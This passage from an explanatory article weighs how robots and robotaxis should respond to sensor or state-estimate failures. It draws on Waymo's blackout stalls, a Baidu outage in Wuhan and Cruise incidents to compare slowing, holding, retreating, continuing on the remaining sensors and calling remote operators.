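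SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

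No sensor had to fail for this to happen. The cars could detect that the lights were dark, but some lacked enough confidence to cross. Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, rather than change how they stop, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively.

A stop can be worse on a faster road. In 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

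### Between stopping and carrying on

A robot has other options, and each depends on different information.

| Response | What the robot must still have right | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Its own speed, and clear space as far as it needs to stop | It reaches the hazard anyway, only later |
| Hold position | Its position or balance, and that nobody is trapped or about to hit it | It drifts, keeps pressing on someone or blocks the way |
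| Retreat along the path just travelled | The path, and that it is still clear | It hits someone who has stepped behind it |
| Continue on the remaining sensors | Which sensor has failed, and how fast the error grows | It relies on the faulty sensor, or continues too long |
| Ask a remote operator | That it needs help, and that the operator's view is current | Nobody answers, or the operator acts on old images |

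**Slowing down** reduces the force of any collision and gives the robot time to collect better data. In traffic, it is also safer for the vehicle behind than a sudden stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres a second, one 15 metres behind the other, and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the front car also brakes that hard, the rear car needs about 7.5 metres more than it has. If the front car slows at 2 metres per second squared, the rear car can stop with plenty of room. Cruise warned in another recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, that unexpected braking may increase the risk of being hit from behind.

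But slowing down helps only if the robot uses the time it gains. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars whose software could recognise a flooded road and slow down, but might still drive into the water on faster roads. An empty car had done this in San Antonio in April, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Similarly, at a tenth of its speed, the arm with the frozen image would take ten seconds instead of one to pass the cup, but it would still pass the cup unless the image recovered or somebody intervened.

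**Holding position** suits an arm with brakes and working joint sensors, because the arm can hold still without a camera. It also takes time and sometimes energy. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that some Waymo cars ran out of battery while stuck in gridlock during the July 2026 holiday. Those cars then needed towing or charging and could not pull away when the road cleared.

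**Retreating** is attractive because the robot has just passed through the space behind it without hitting anything. An arm can retrace its path from recorded joint angles alone, and doing so can release a trapped hand. But the path may no longer be clear. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second can cover 3.2 metres in two seconds, so a blind retreat should be short and slow. Retreating also assumes that nothing is caught on the robot. Reversing would have been no safer for the woman under the Cruise car than driving forward.

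**Continuing on the remaining sensors** requires the robot to identify the faulty one, which is often harder than detecting that something is wrong. It also requires a time limit. The warehouse robot that lost its position fixes had a typical error of 35 cm after ten seconds. If its aisle leaves room for an error of 70 cm, twice that typical error, the robot could drive on for about ten seconds but not for a minute.

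**Asking a remote operator** adds human judgement, but an operator who receives the frozen image has no better view than the policy. The number of operators matters as well. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, who take 30 seconds per request and can therefore answer 40 a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and hardly anyone waits. If a power cut makes every car ask again after five minutes of driving, the wait settles where

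number of cars = answers per minute × (minutes of driving + minutes of waiting).

This gives 800 = 40 × (5 + 15), so each car waits an average of 15 minutes, including the time spent answering. These numbers are invented, but a service that works well on ordinary days can collapse in this way when one event affects every car. A company could reduce the wait by answering for a whole group of cars at once, or by letting a car that has a good view of the intersection cross without permission after a certain time.

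### Why many engineers still prefer to stop

People who favour a plain stop can accept most of these examples and still defend the rule because it is easier to certify. Engineers mainly have to prove that the robot detects the trigger and that the brakes work, and establish the stopping distance. If the software chooses among five responses using four yes-or-no estimates, engineers must examine sixteen cases, and an error in one estimate can select the wrong manoeuvre. The Cruise car's software had a choice of responses and selected the wrong one, and the company's remedy was to make the car remain stopped.

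Stopping is also easier for people nearby to predict. A worker can stand clear of a stopped arm and expect it to stay still, whereas an arm that might retreat can trap someone on the other side. Emergency workers reached the woman in San Francisco about eight minutes after the crash and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. They could not have worked safely beside a car that might move again.

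During the power cut, some people defended Waymo's cars on similar grounds. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) asks whether it was wrong to expect them to play it safe when the traffic lights failed. It probably wasn't wrong for one car at one intersection, but the same caution can be reckless across a fleet, because hundreds of stopped cars block ambulances. In fast traffic, a stop may also surprise the driver behind.

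Koopman's position seems the most reasonable for cars. He agrees that a car should normally leave the traffic lanes quickly, but says that after a collision it should first wait for a person to assess the scene. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane because it had hit a cardboard box. But the rule only requires the state estimate to be right about whether the car has hit something and whether that was another vehicle. Cruise's software got both right on the night of the crash. It was wrong about where the woman was and where the lane ended, neither of which matters if the car stays still.
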